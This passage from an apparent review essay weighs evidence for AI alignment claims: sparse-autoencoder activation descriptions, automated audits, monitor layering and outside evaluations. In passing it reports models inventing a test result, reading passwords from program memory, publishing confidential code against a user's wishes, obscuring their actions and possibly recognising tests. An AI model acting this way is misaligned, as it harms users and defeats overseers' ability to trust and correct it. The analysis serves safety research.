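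The same difficulty arises in a conversation from an automated audit, in which the model gave good advice to an emotionally dependent user over many simulated months. The descriptions included labels for the conversation such as "reward-model scoring example", and they were correct that it was a test. There is slight independent evidence that the model knew this, because much later it briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay. A stronger test would be to suppress the supposed awareness and check whether the model's behavior changed.

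The team also chose transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so the findings can't show how often such states occur in ordinary use, or whether any occur when the model's behaviour looked fine. Running the same pipeline on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would help with both. The card gives no error rate for the descriptions, and for an earlier Claude model they got most details of a text wrong. Applying the findings to the released model also assumes that later training did not change the relevant states.

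The exercise still seems worthwhile as a search for problems. Each pattern is a hypothesis that Anthropic could test in other ways, and some, like the invented test result, show misconduct that people can verify without the autoencoder. But these findings only weakly support the conclusion that there is no serious misalignment, because we don't know how often the method misses problems.

Anthropic used other tools on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of an online summary, describes a sparse autoencoder trained at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with units labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to estimate which units had a causal effect. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the same summary, reports that units for concealment and manipulation were active during episodes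 of reckless behaviour, including reading passwords and keys from the memory of running programs and publishing confidential code against the user's wishes.

This is more informative than a list of active units, because the gradients connect the units to the output. But a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change to a unit, and doesn't test whether the unit's label is accurate. A unit labelled "concealment" might respond to any text about hidden files. Anthropic's own conclusion about Mythos Preview depended on distinguishing the model's actions from its goals. It acknowledged that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they did, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals.

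Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its case for the model on behaviour. It cites an automated audit, "the most comprehensive alignment test we run", which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model Anthropic had tested. These results are direct evidence of how the model behaves in similar scenarios, but applying them to other conditions requires assuming that the model does not behave differently in tests. The model's *System Card* (2026) keeps Anthropic's overall judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and refers to the August risk report for the argument.

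An outside evaluation can fill the gap only for the claims it covers. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and studied how much the model could speed up AI research at Anthropic. In its summary, METR explicitly leaves open whether the model has any particular alignment properties. The evaluation therefore can't support a claim in a safety case that the model has good aims, because METR did not test them.

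*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for Anthropic's next model and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But it complains that the company collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it asks what result on the biology tests would have been high enough to cross one. The same question applies to the activation descriptions. If nobody has said beforehand which finding would count as a serious concern, it is hard to know how much reassurance to take from not finding one.

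New evidence does change the judgements, though the clearest example so far comes from incidents rather than interpretability. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### How much assurance to expect

Olah's work on transcoders reflects the view that people should trust an explanation only if it follows the model's own mechanism. That standard suits claims about new conditions, but it is stricter than necessary for claims about familiar inputs.

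Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in advanced models, because the methods make too many errors and a failure to find deception doesn't prove that there is none. He still considers interpretability worth having as one of several layers of protection, partly because a good enough deceiver would pass tests of its outputs.

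How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the others. Take two monitors like the one in the table, each with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and count an alarm only when both go off. If their errors are independent, a million cases produce about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms are real. If they make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing, and there are still only 95 true alarms among 10,094. A probe may be partly independent of a monitor that reads text, because it uses different information. But Gorbett and colleagues found that switching from outputs to activations did not make the errors of different models less correlated. When one Claude model investigates another and Claude also sorts the findings, shared blind spots are a worry, and human review may not remove all of them.

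In late 2025 Nanda's team proposed a more pragmatic approach: judging interpretability by how useful it is on proxy tasks. These stand in for a real safety problem and can be measured, such as finding an aim that someone has planted in a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside an ambitious one that seeks complete mechanistic understanding. An advantage of proxy tasks is that they can clearly show when one method does worse than another, as when probes built from sparse autoencoders lost to ordinary probes.

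The safety claim about a monitor is almost entirely that it is useful, so the pragmatic test is the right one as long as the test cases are realistic. When the claim is about hidden aims, the pragmatic test has the same problem as Olah's standard: researchers have no confirmed natural example to compare with the aims they plant. They are in a better position when a tool leads them to something they can check without it, such as the faulty training examples behind Claude's unexpected Russian answers.
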